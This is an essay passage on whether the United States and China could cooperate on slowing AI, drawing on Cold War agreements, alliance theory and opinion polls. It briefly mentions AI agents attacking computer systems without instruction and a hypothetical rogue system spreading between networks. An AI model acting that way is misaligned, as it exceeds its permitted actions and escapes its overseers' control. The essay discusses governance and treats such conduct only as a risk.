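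*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, who proposed it to American officials in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments included versions of it in disarmament proposals in 1962, before the crisis, but the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament plan, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. After the crisis the two sides agreed to the line by itself, and they signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. Shared danger played a larger part in this agreement than it did in the cooperation on smallpox. Neither government could gain from a war that began by mistake, and the near-disaster led them to accept a proposal they had let stall.

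The hotline linked two teletype machines, which print typed messages, rather than two telephones, because officials feared that leaders on the phone might lose their tempers, decide too quickly or be mistranslated. Each government ran the equipment on its own territory and had to deliver messages promptly to its leader. If the cable failed, a radio circuit would take over. President Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward".

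According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. One message from Kosygin took 43 minutes to reach Johnson with a translation, compared with about half a day in 1962. It left Moscow's machine at 9:48 and reached him at 10:31, according to the American record in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

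The best example of the hotline's value came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American forces were going to help the ship. Without that message, Kosygin might have misread their movements. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had.

Simon and Simon are less impressed by the rest of the exchange. The line went unused in the three weeks before the war. They suspect that the Soviets drafted Kosygin's first message before the fighting began, perhaps to play for time while their Arab allies fought on. On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. The Americans replied calmly, though the line could have carried a less patient reply just as fast. The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended.

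Simon and Simon also found that the hotline worked faster than the rest of the crisis response. Moscow instructed a KGB officer to find out informally, over lunch with an American official, how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the lunch took place too late to influence the crisis. An AI warning line could have the same problem. If a rogue system were spreading between networks, leaders could talk within minutes, but their engineers might need days to work out whose system it was and what it was doing.

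Both governments valued the line enough to keep improving it. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite links and in 1984 to add fax machines, which let them send maps and charts. They updated the arrangement again in 1988.

### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. Aircraft flew dangerously close to ships and to one another. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions, away from publicity. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other.

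Delegations also met every year to go through complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a dispute in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times in one month around an American ship observing a Soviet exercise. The U.S. Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to deal with violations, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim the Americans had broken the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the extravagant social outings outside the city. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

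In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was a hawk in a government very suspicious of Moscow, so his praise is fairly good evidence that the agreement worked. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

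These arrangements probably lowered the chance of an accidental war, though nobody can say by how much. They did very little to limit weapons. FAS notes that the naval agreement had no direct effect on the size or weaponry of either side's forces. The Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The total American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, but the United States then put several warheads on each of many missiles, so the number of warheads that could strike the Soviet Union kept rising. The day after signing the naval agreement, the two governments did sign the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which limited their missile launchers for five years. But the official commentary on it describes it as essentially a "holding action", and it did not limit warheads.

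### Five conditions, and how AI compares

All three arrangements had features that made cooperation easier. The last column shows how a joint slowdown in AI scores on each condition.

| Condition | Smallpox campaign | Hotline | Incidents at Sea | AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation costs no military advantage | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Poor: a state may give up a decisive lead |
| Each side can see whether the other complies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor to fair: buildings are visible, software is not |
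| People already have proof of the danger | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Fair: small failures only |
| The two sides can divide the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair: they can divide research but not restraint |
| A near-disaster came first | No | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Fair: some alarming incidents, but no Cuba |

Giving away vaccine did not weaken the Soviet Union militarily, and neither side lost any advantage by being able to send a message. The navies gave up some freedom to harass each other. A state that slowed its AI development could lose the race and whatever the winner gets. A warning line for AI incidents would require a much smaller sacrifice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Washington announced plans for such a line in September 2026, but the summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. The smaller sacrifice may explain why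 Washington was willing to plan the line.

Compliance was easier to see in the Cold War cases than it would be with AI. Health workers could count vaccine doses and find outbreaks, and a sailor could see a ship that came too close. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether a computer inside is designing drugs or training a superintelligence. Yang adds that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and have clear chains of command, while most AI risk lacks these features. A slowdown that covered only the very largest training projects would be easier to check, which is why the score for visible compliance is not simply "poor".

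People could see the harm smallpox did. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, but everyone knew what the bombs could do, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown how a war might start. AI agents have attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, which proves that control can fail on a small scale. Experts still disagree about whether it could fail permanently, and a government that wants to race can choose to listen to those who doubt it.

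The Soviet Union had the factories to make smallpox vaccine and the United States had money, so each supplied what the other lacked. Rival states could divide AI safety research in the same way, for example with one studying how to detect hidden goals and the other how to shut systems down. But they would all have to show restraint, because one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Eradication also depended on every country, since a single country with smallpox could have reinfected its neighbours. However, no government gained anything by keeping its outbreaks going, whereas the last country to go on building powerful AI might gain a great deal.

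The Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders who had the power to approve a hotline, and they signed the agreement within eight months. It helped that both governments already had a proposal on paper. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened some company leaders and employees, but nothing has yet brought two governments to the edge of catastrophe. The smallpox campaign shows that rival states can sometimes cooperate without a near-disaster. They may need one, though, before they take action that requires a large sacrifice, and an AI crisis might not stop short of an actual disaster.

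Of these conditions, military advantage and visibility probably matter most. The Soviet Union knew smallpox was deadly, but it still kept the virus as a weapon when doing so seemed useful and nobody could check.

### How much hope the cases justify

An optimist can say that rivals do not need to trust or like each other to cooperate. The smallpox campaign continued through the Vietnam War and several wars in the countries where its teams worked, and the naval meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. Modest agreements can also change behaviour, as the navies' annual complaints did, and officials who deal with each other regularly have someone to call when things go wrong.

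A sceptic would reply that the superpowers cooperated where they had to give up little. The $98 million spent on ending smallpox was tiny beside their military budgets, and they made accidents less likely while continuing to build the weapons that made accidents dangerous. An agreement to build less AI would require states to give up much more than either case did.

The sceptic's reading explains more of the evidence, because it accounts for both the donated vaccine and the hidden weapon. For AI, it implies that hotlines and some shared safety work are realistic even when relations are bad, but that a slowdown is much less likely. It doesn't easily explain the INF Treaty of 1987, in which both sides gave up missiles they had spent years building. But that treaty let each side inspect the other's bases and watch its missiles being destroyed, and it came only when Gorbachev had strong domestic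 reasons to want it. An AI slowdown would need an equally convincing way to check data centres, and leaders in both capitals who thought winning was worth less than it now appears to be.

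## What happens to cooperation when the common enemy is gone

Even if both governments agreed to slow AI down, the agreement would have to last as long as the danger, which could be decades. Alliances against a common enemy often don't last, and some have broken down while the enemy was still fighting. An agreement to hold back until scientists have solved alignment might be especially fragile, because both sides would know from the start what would end it.

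### Theories of why allies part

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that conflict with outsiders pulls a group together. He concluded that complete victory can be bad for a group, because its members' old differences matter again once the enemy has gone. The American sociologist Lewis Coser added in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that an outside threat unites people only if they already think their group is worth preserving and see the threat as a danger to all of them. Otherwise, the threat may break the group up.

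Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science, and concluded that outside conflict sometimes unites a group, depending on several other factors. Rival states seem hard to unite this way, since the United States and China barely form a group in Coser's sense.

The best-known theory about states is the political scientist Stephen Walt's "balance of threat". In *The origins of alliances*, Walt drew on diplomatic history and a detailed study of the Middle East from 1955 to 1979. He found that states ally against whichever state threatens them, which is not always the most powerful one. A state looks more threatening if it is strong, close, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. Rivals should therefore cooperate when each fears a third party more than it fears the other, and stop when that changes. By the same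 reasoning, two rival governments would cooperate over AI only as long as they feared the technology more than they feared each other.

*Why alliances endure or collapse* (Walt, 1997) gives three common reasons why alliances collapse: the members come to see the threat differently, find other ways to protect themselves, or start to doubt their partners. All three could happen with AI. A slowdown that worked would prevent accidents, and after some quiet years people might decide the danger had been exaggerated. One side might also believe it had solved alignment by itself, or suspect the other of cheating.

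The political scientist Robert Keohane explained in *After Hegemony* (1984) why cooperation can outlast the conditions that produced it. International institutions are hard to create, but once they exist, they make it easier to negotiate and give governments information about one another. States may therefore keep an institution they would no longer bother to set up. Keohane was writing mainly about trade, money and oil, where both sides usually gain from further dealings. His argument is weaker for an agreement that stops each side from doing something it wants to do.

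### Four alliances

In 1939 Stalin and Hitler made a pact and divided Poland between them. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, offered Stalin help the same day, and the United States entered the war in December. The Americans sent the Soviet Union huge quantities of trucks, aircraft and food but did not share the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed not to tell any other country about it without each other's consent. Soviet spies were already trying to steal the secret. President Truman did not mention a powerful new weapon to Stalin until July 1945, eleven weeks after Germany surrendered. By 1947 Truman was promising to support countries that resisted communism, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

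The atomic bomb is the closest parallel to AI in the wartime alliance. The Allies shared what would help defeat Hitler, but the Americans withheld the bomb technology, which would matter most after the war.

The Chinese Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had been trying to destroy the Communists for nearly ten years when two of his own generals kidnapped him in December 1936 and pressed him to fight Japan instead. The two sides formalized an alliance after Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937, and Communist troops nominally joined the national army. But the Communists were expanding behind Japanese lines, and the Nationalists feared what they would do with the territory after the war. In January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of eastern China, Nationalist troops surrounded a Communist column of about 9,000 people in Anhui province and killed or captured most of them. The alliance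 formally lasted until Japan surrendered in 1945. Full civil war followed in 1946, and the Communists won in 1949.

*External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) reports that Mao Zedong attributed his victory partly to the principle of allying with a lesser enemy against a more immediate one. An ally who follows that principle is still an enemy, and Chiang had no reason to think that his alliance with Mao had ended their rivalry.

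The United States and China began cooperating against the Soviet Union in the 1970s, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the United States and China established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. By the early 1980s, American equipment in western China was monitoring Soviet missile tests. In May 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing to repair Soviet relations with China, and on 4 June the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Washington suspended arms sales to China. In 1996 it sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters.

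It is hard to say how much of this drift came from losing the common enemy, because the killings happened just as the Soviet threat was fading. Trade also gave the two countries another reason to cooperate. It grew enormously in the 1990s and 2000s, so the end of the threat weakened their military relationship much more than their economic one.

Russia and the United States cooperated against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vladimir Putin offered intelligence on Afghanistan and accepted American bases in Central Asia. That December, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty limiting missile defences, which Russia wanted to keep. Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and NATO admitted the Baltic states in 2004. That September, terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 300 people died. The attack did not revive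 the partnership. Putin hinted that outsiders who feared Russia's strength were helping the terrorists. He denounced American dominance in a speech in Munich in 2007, and Russia invaded Georgia in 2008.

Only the alliance against Hitler broke down after its enemy was defeated. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists fought each other while still at war with Japan, and Russia and the United States drifted apart while terrorists were still attacking both. In these two cases the enemy remained, but the partners had come to worry more about each other, as Walt's theory would predict. Cooperation on AI could easily fail in the same way. Governments might abandon an agreement because something else had become more urgent, even if they still believed in the danger.

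### Two centuries of alliances and disputes

Famous cases may not be typical. Maoz, Terris and colleagues (2007), in *What is the enemy of my enemy?*, used data from 1816 to 2001 to test the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. They treated the world's states as a network and compared each pair's direct relationship with its indirect ties through shared allies and enemies. If the saying were true, states with a common enemy should ally with each other and not fight.

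States that shared the same enemies and allies were unusually likely to be allies and enemies of each other at the same time. Such mixed relationships were more common between strategic rivals, neighbours and states of similar strength, and less common between democracies, close trading partners and members of the same international organisations. Mixed relationships also made conflict more likely.

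States with a common enemy are often in the same region and have more to do with each other, so they have more chances both to ally and to fight than a pair like Bolivia and Mongolia. Lerner's *Structural Balance in Signed Networks* (2016) therefore tests how a common enemy affected alliances and military disputes from 1885 to 2001, first among all pairs of states and then among only those that were either allied or in a dispute. The table converts Lerner's estimates into odds ratios, so a figure of 2 means that one additional common enemy in the previous year doubled the odds.

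| Outcome | No controls | With controls for past relations, distance, trade, power and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute, among all pairs | 2.0 | No clear effect |
| Alliance, among all pairs | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Dispute, among pairs with a tie | 0.8 | No clear effect |
| Alliance, among pairs with a tie | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Lerner considers the lower two rows the proper test and concludes that the old saying holds fairly well, since a common enemy makes a tie between two states more likely to be an alliance. That may be the better comparison for the United States and China, which cannot ignore each other. But the effect is modest compared with that of the two states' history. Among all pairs, in the model with all the controls, a dispute in one year multiplied the odds of another the next year by about 12, while a common enemy made no clear difference.

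The pattern also varies over time. *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations* (Oishi and Sakuwa, 2020) counts lasting rivalries instead of disputes, because states can be enemies even in years without a clash, as the United States and the Soviet Union were. It calls a group of three states balanced if all three are allies or if two allies share a rival. Balanced groups were more common than chance would produce from 1816 to 1866 and from 1942 to 2009, but not clearly so in between. Large blocs such as NATO could account for much of this, because they contain many groups of three allies. *Balance correlations, agentic zeros, and networks* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Doreian, 2023) analyses 192 years of data and finds strong evidence mainly for the idea that a friend's friend is a friend, which does not involve enemies.

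A common enemy seems to push states together, but weakly and unreliably. All these studies are about enemies that are themselves states, so they provide little evidence of how large an effect a dangerous technology would have.

### The problem of the expected end

Partners who expect to become rivals again may behave like rivals now. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested this in a laboratory game in which two allied players competed against a third for a prize. Each player paid for "effort", and a side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort. If the allies won, they split the prize equally in some versions of the game and had to compete against each other for it in others.

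The theory is easiest to see with a prize of 450, the amount in a later version of the game. If two allies will share the prize equally, each can gain 225, while their opponent can gain 450. If all the players care only about money, the allies should spend 50 between them and the opponent 100, which gives the allies a one in three chance of winning. If the allies must fight each other for the prize, each can expect to spend 112.5 on that second contest, so beating the opponent is worth only 112.5 to each of them. They should then spend 18 between them and the opponent 72, which lowers the allies' chance of winning to one in five.

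Real players behaved roughly like this. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out* (2012), allies who knew they would share the winnings peacefully together spent only half as much as their opponent, and those who expected to fight each other spent even less. After winning, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. The finding that expecting a later fight reduced effort is less secure than it looks, because a 2010 draft of *Brothers in Arms* reported that it did not, and the published article reversed that conclusion.

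In a follow-up, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), the same economists let the winning allies choose between splitting the prize and fighting over it. Two equally strong allies could expect half as much from fighting as from an equal split. But when the split was unequal, the ally with the smaller share tended to start a fight, even when this meant a lower expected payoff. Allies foresaw this and put less effort into fighting the common opponent. Most promised in advance to share peacefully when their partners could see the promise, but these promises were not binding and did not make peace more likely.

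In Niou and Zeigler's model, allies who fear betrayal arm more heavily, because each can use its arms against the other if the alliance breaks up. With three equally rich players, two allies who trust each other completely win 44% of the time. If they think there is an even chance of falling out, they win 56% of the time, because neither dares to leave the fighting to the other.

Both models can be right, because they describe different contributions. Partners hold back contributions they cannot recover and build up capabilities they can later use against each other, which makes restraint in AI harder. A state that expects renewed rivalry has less reason to share its research or leave data centres unbuilt, and more reason to stockpile chips and train engineers, since those will be just as useful after the agreement ends.

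### An agreement that lasts until alignment is solved

Suppose the United States and China agree to hold back until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe. Partial progress on safety could end the agreement long before AI was safe. In the original two-state example, with C = 8 and a 10% risk of catastrophe if one state races, each state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to do the same. If joint research cuts the risk from one state racing to 6%, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 from holding back, so the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If both states then race, and two racers are still one and a half times as dangerous as one, the risk of catastrophe is 9%.

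Solving alignment completely would remove the shared danger, but the United States and China would still be competing. If the United States had better chips, it might win a safe race 80% of the time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the end of the agreement would then raise the expected value for the United States from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower China's from 0.5 to 0.2. American officials would have a reason to declare alignment solved as early as possible, and Chinese officials would have a reason to keep finding problems. Both could argue in technical language, and outsiders would struggle to tell an honest doubt from a tactical one.

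A state may turn down something that would benefit it if its rival would benefit more, which political scientists call a problem of relative gains. This problem would affect safety research. If American scientists found a method to make AI trustworthy that worked best on the most advanced chips, sharing it would help China less than it helped the United States. A state that found the method first could also keep it secret, leave the agreement and race with an AI it trusted while its rival still feared its own.

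Rival states are somewhat more likely to keep cooperating if they don't know when the shared danger will end. If two states know that a treaty will expire in ten years, neither has much to lose by cheating in the tenth year. Each can foresee this, which gives it a reason to cheat in the ninth, and so on back to the start. Nobody knows when scientists will solve alignment, so there is no known final year from which to reason backward. But if progress is visible, both sides will see the end coming and prepare for it.

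The Max Planck economists recommend that allies agree before the contest how they will divide the prize. For AI, the American and Chinese governments would have to settle early what each could build and what each would receive once AI was safe. The follow-up experiment suggests that an unequal offer, such as a place for China as America's junior partner, could make a breakdown more likely, and that a non-binding promise to stay peaceful would help little. A binding promise would be better, but it is hard to see who could enforce it against the first state to own a superintelligence.

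### What has made cooperation last

Cooperation lasts most consistently when it demands little of the states involved. The Moscow–Washington hotline outlived the Cold War, and the United States and Russia, which hold the last official stocks of smallpox virus, still allow inspections by the World Health Organization. The two countries have also continued to warn each other about terrorists. In March 2024, during the war in Ukraine, American officials warned Russia of a planned attack in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. A channel that requires little effort can therefore survive even during a war, but the warnings sent through it may not be believed. The pattern is partly true by definition, since states have little reason to end cooperation that demands nothing of them.

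The evidence for routine contact and shared institutions is more mixed. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, the enemy it was founded to resist, and Walt notes that strong leadership can help an existing alliance through such strains. But most NATO members were already friends. Even friendship may not be enough, since *Fading Friendships* (2012) argues that shared democracy binds allies less as democracy becomes more common. Maoz and colleagues found fewer mixed relationships among states that belonged to the same organisations, but states may join organisations with countries they already get on with. Rival governments can cut off contact whenever they like. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, China suspended several channels for military talks with the United States. The channels were meant to prevent accidents, which had become more likely, and China agreed to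 restore them only in November 2023.

Verification seems to have done the most to sustain actual restraint, though there are few cases to judge by. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in July 1991, included inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union collapsed five months later, but Russia took over its treaty obligations and both sides made the cuts. Under a successor treaty, New START, inspections ran from 2011 until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. The INF Treaty offers a rough contrast. Its inspections ended in 2001, and American officials later said that Russia had begun developing a banned missile in the mid-2000s. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

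This timing is suggestive, but Russia's motives had changed as well, and inspections cannot make a government want to stay in a treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Cheating on these treaties would also have gained either side little, while Aschenbrenner argued that cheating on an AI agreement could give one side a decisive advantage.

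## What surveys show about AI as a shared threat or a contest

A government will find it easier to agree to restraint and stick to it if its citizens fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear losing to a rival. Pollsters have asked Americans about both fears many times. Most want AI development to slow down, and most also think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead. Much less is known about opinion in China, but people there seem to be less afraid of AI.

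### An experiment with three messages

In 2018, before ChatGPT's release, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test, an experiment within a survey of 2,000 Americans. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 Center for the Governance of AI report, describes the experiment.

Everyone first read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

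- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This article quoted Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This one quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, so respondents could agree with the second policy without wanting a slowdown.

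On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. Only the Musk article changed opinion noticeably, by reducing support for military AI. The appeal to common humanity had little effect, and none of the articles increased support for cooperation much.

Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% drop in support for military AI. This could mean that the share of people who agreed fell by 27 percentage points, an enormous effect for one short article, or that the average answer fell by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, a modest effect. The smaller effect seems more likely because the Center for the Governance of AI reports another result from the same survey in points on a five-point scale. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

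The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war, so the two articles differed mainly in the quotation and the speaker. The results are therefore weak evidence that fear is more persuasive than appeals to humanity. The danger in both articles was a war between the two countries rather than an AI that nobody could control, so the experiment tested fear of the race more than fear of a common enemy.

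Support for cooperation was almost uncorrelated with support for more military AI (the correlation was −0.05). Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also wanted more military AI. If a government pursues both, its rival may take the weapons more seriously than the offer to cooperate.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on each of five problems. Respondents gave alignment the highest average likelihood, 48%, and preventing invasive surveillance the lowest, 40%. This fits Hinton's view that rivals' interests overlap most on keeping AI under control, though the gap is small.

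### What Americans fear and want in 2026

Fear of AI is now widespread in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the 2018 survey, only 12% expected highly capable AI to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. The comparison exaggerates the change, because people can be somewhat concerned about a disaster without expecting it to happen.

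Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between a news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

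CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says the public in September wanted to slow AI but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

The common-enemy hypothesis requires people to fear AI itself, but in a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears human misuse might be thinking of criminals, American companies or the Chinese government, and only fear of the Chinese government would be a reason to race.

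Many of them probably have American companies at least partly in mind, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Research on threats within people's own group suggests that this distrust might make Americans more open to a deal with China, but none of these pollsters tested that.

### How much Americans want to lead

Two surveys seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% considered it important, in a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports 43%, in a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

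Most of the gap comes from how the two organisations counted, though opinion may also have changed in a year. RAND used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted every answer of 6 or more. Pew counted only people who said "extremely" or "very" important. Another 34% told Pew that leading was somewhat important, and adding them brings Pew's figure to 77%, slightly above RAND's.

RAND's headline also overstates its data. Only 37% of respondents chose a 10, the score that meant AI leadership was critical to the national interest. Together, the two surveys suggest that about four in ten Americans care a great deal about leading in AI, and about as many care somewhat.

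In the Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans thought it extremely or very important to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

RAND's most useful finding for the common-enemy hypothesis is that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China, not from fears about AI. If so, teaching Americans more about AI may do little to make a Chinese lead seem less threatening.

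According to Pew, 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and 12% think the United States is, with the rest unsure or calling it even. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most of whom saw China as ahead in capability but trusted it less. These views could weaken support for restraint, since people who think a distrusted rival is ahead may see a joint slowdown as locking in its lead.

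### How the question shapes the answer

Polls of the same public can produce nearly opposite headlines. In November 2025, the technology industry group TechNet polled 1,978 registered voters, and its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69% would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the AI race. A month later, Fox News also polled registered voters. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten of them preferred a careful approach over rapid progress.

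*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey that gave respondents a harder choice. The polling company Change Research, where Swartz works, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026.

| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | How they would feel if adversaries like China were winning | 69% would be concerned |
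| Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour |

The same voter could honestly give all four answers. Calling a Chinese victory worrying is easy, and TechNet did not ask what voters would give up to prevent it. Fox News offered a choice, but few people will reject being careful. Swartz's question is the best of the four because it named a sacrifice and said that China would benefit.

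Even so, it's unclear how much Swartz's respondents were willing to give up. Swartz reports a majority without giving its size, and voters had to accept only that China might take the lead. An earlier Change Research poll, in March 2025, found majorities for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an American lead, and choose safety when they must pick one.

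Sponsors tend to ask questions that suit them. TechNet's poll also found 75% support for a single national AI policy, which would spare its members from following different rules in different states. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members stand to lose work to AI, commissioned a poll in which guardrails and copyright were both more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Both results could still be accurate.

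All these pollsters asked what the United States should do by itself. The common-enemy hypothesis is about what rivals would do together, and a voter who opposes a slowdown by the United States alone might support one that China joined. Many people in Swartz's majority may be willing to hold back even if China raced, or many may doubt that safety rules would make America lose its lead.

An older survey came a little closer to the question of joint action. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group preferred treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-profits to companies or national governments. But the researchers invited about 8,000 experts, so the 120 who took part may have been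 unusually interested in risk. People who like international institutions in general may also be less willing to accept a treaty with China.

Americans are becoming less hostile to dealing with China. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than half supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. The poll was about China policy in general, so it does not show that fear of AI made anyone more favorable to engagement.

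### Cooperation without much fear in China

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* The students attended Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential careers. This is the most detailed Chinese survey, but it is already old.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
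|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the students doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation, but few thought it threatened humanity. Even if everyone who saw a threat to humanity shared that doubt, at least 43% of the sample must have had the doubt without seeing such a threat. They were presumably more concerned about ordinary dangers. When the students ranked the risks of AI, the largest group put surveillance and loss of privacy first.

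This suggests that people can see a need for cooperation without believing in an AI takeover, which is encouraging for talks and safety rules. The prospects for a slowdown look weaker, since more students opposed a pause than supported one. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite for comparison, between 51% and 61% supported a pause.

A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, showed the same contrast. Nearly 91% of its Chinese respondents wanted ethics, safety and governance rules to be compulsory for AI models used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models.

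Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may give the answers they think the authorities want. The students' support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched the government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, which could have made some of them cautious. The low figure for existential fear is less suspect because the question was less political. But students who had heard little public discussion of the danger might not have thought much about it.

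There is little newer data from China. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua is the state news agency, and it does not name the survey. The figure was 78% in a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, compared with 35% in the United States. The two Chinese figures do not establish a decline, because the surveys may have asked different questions.

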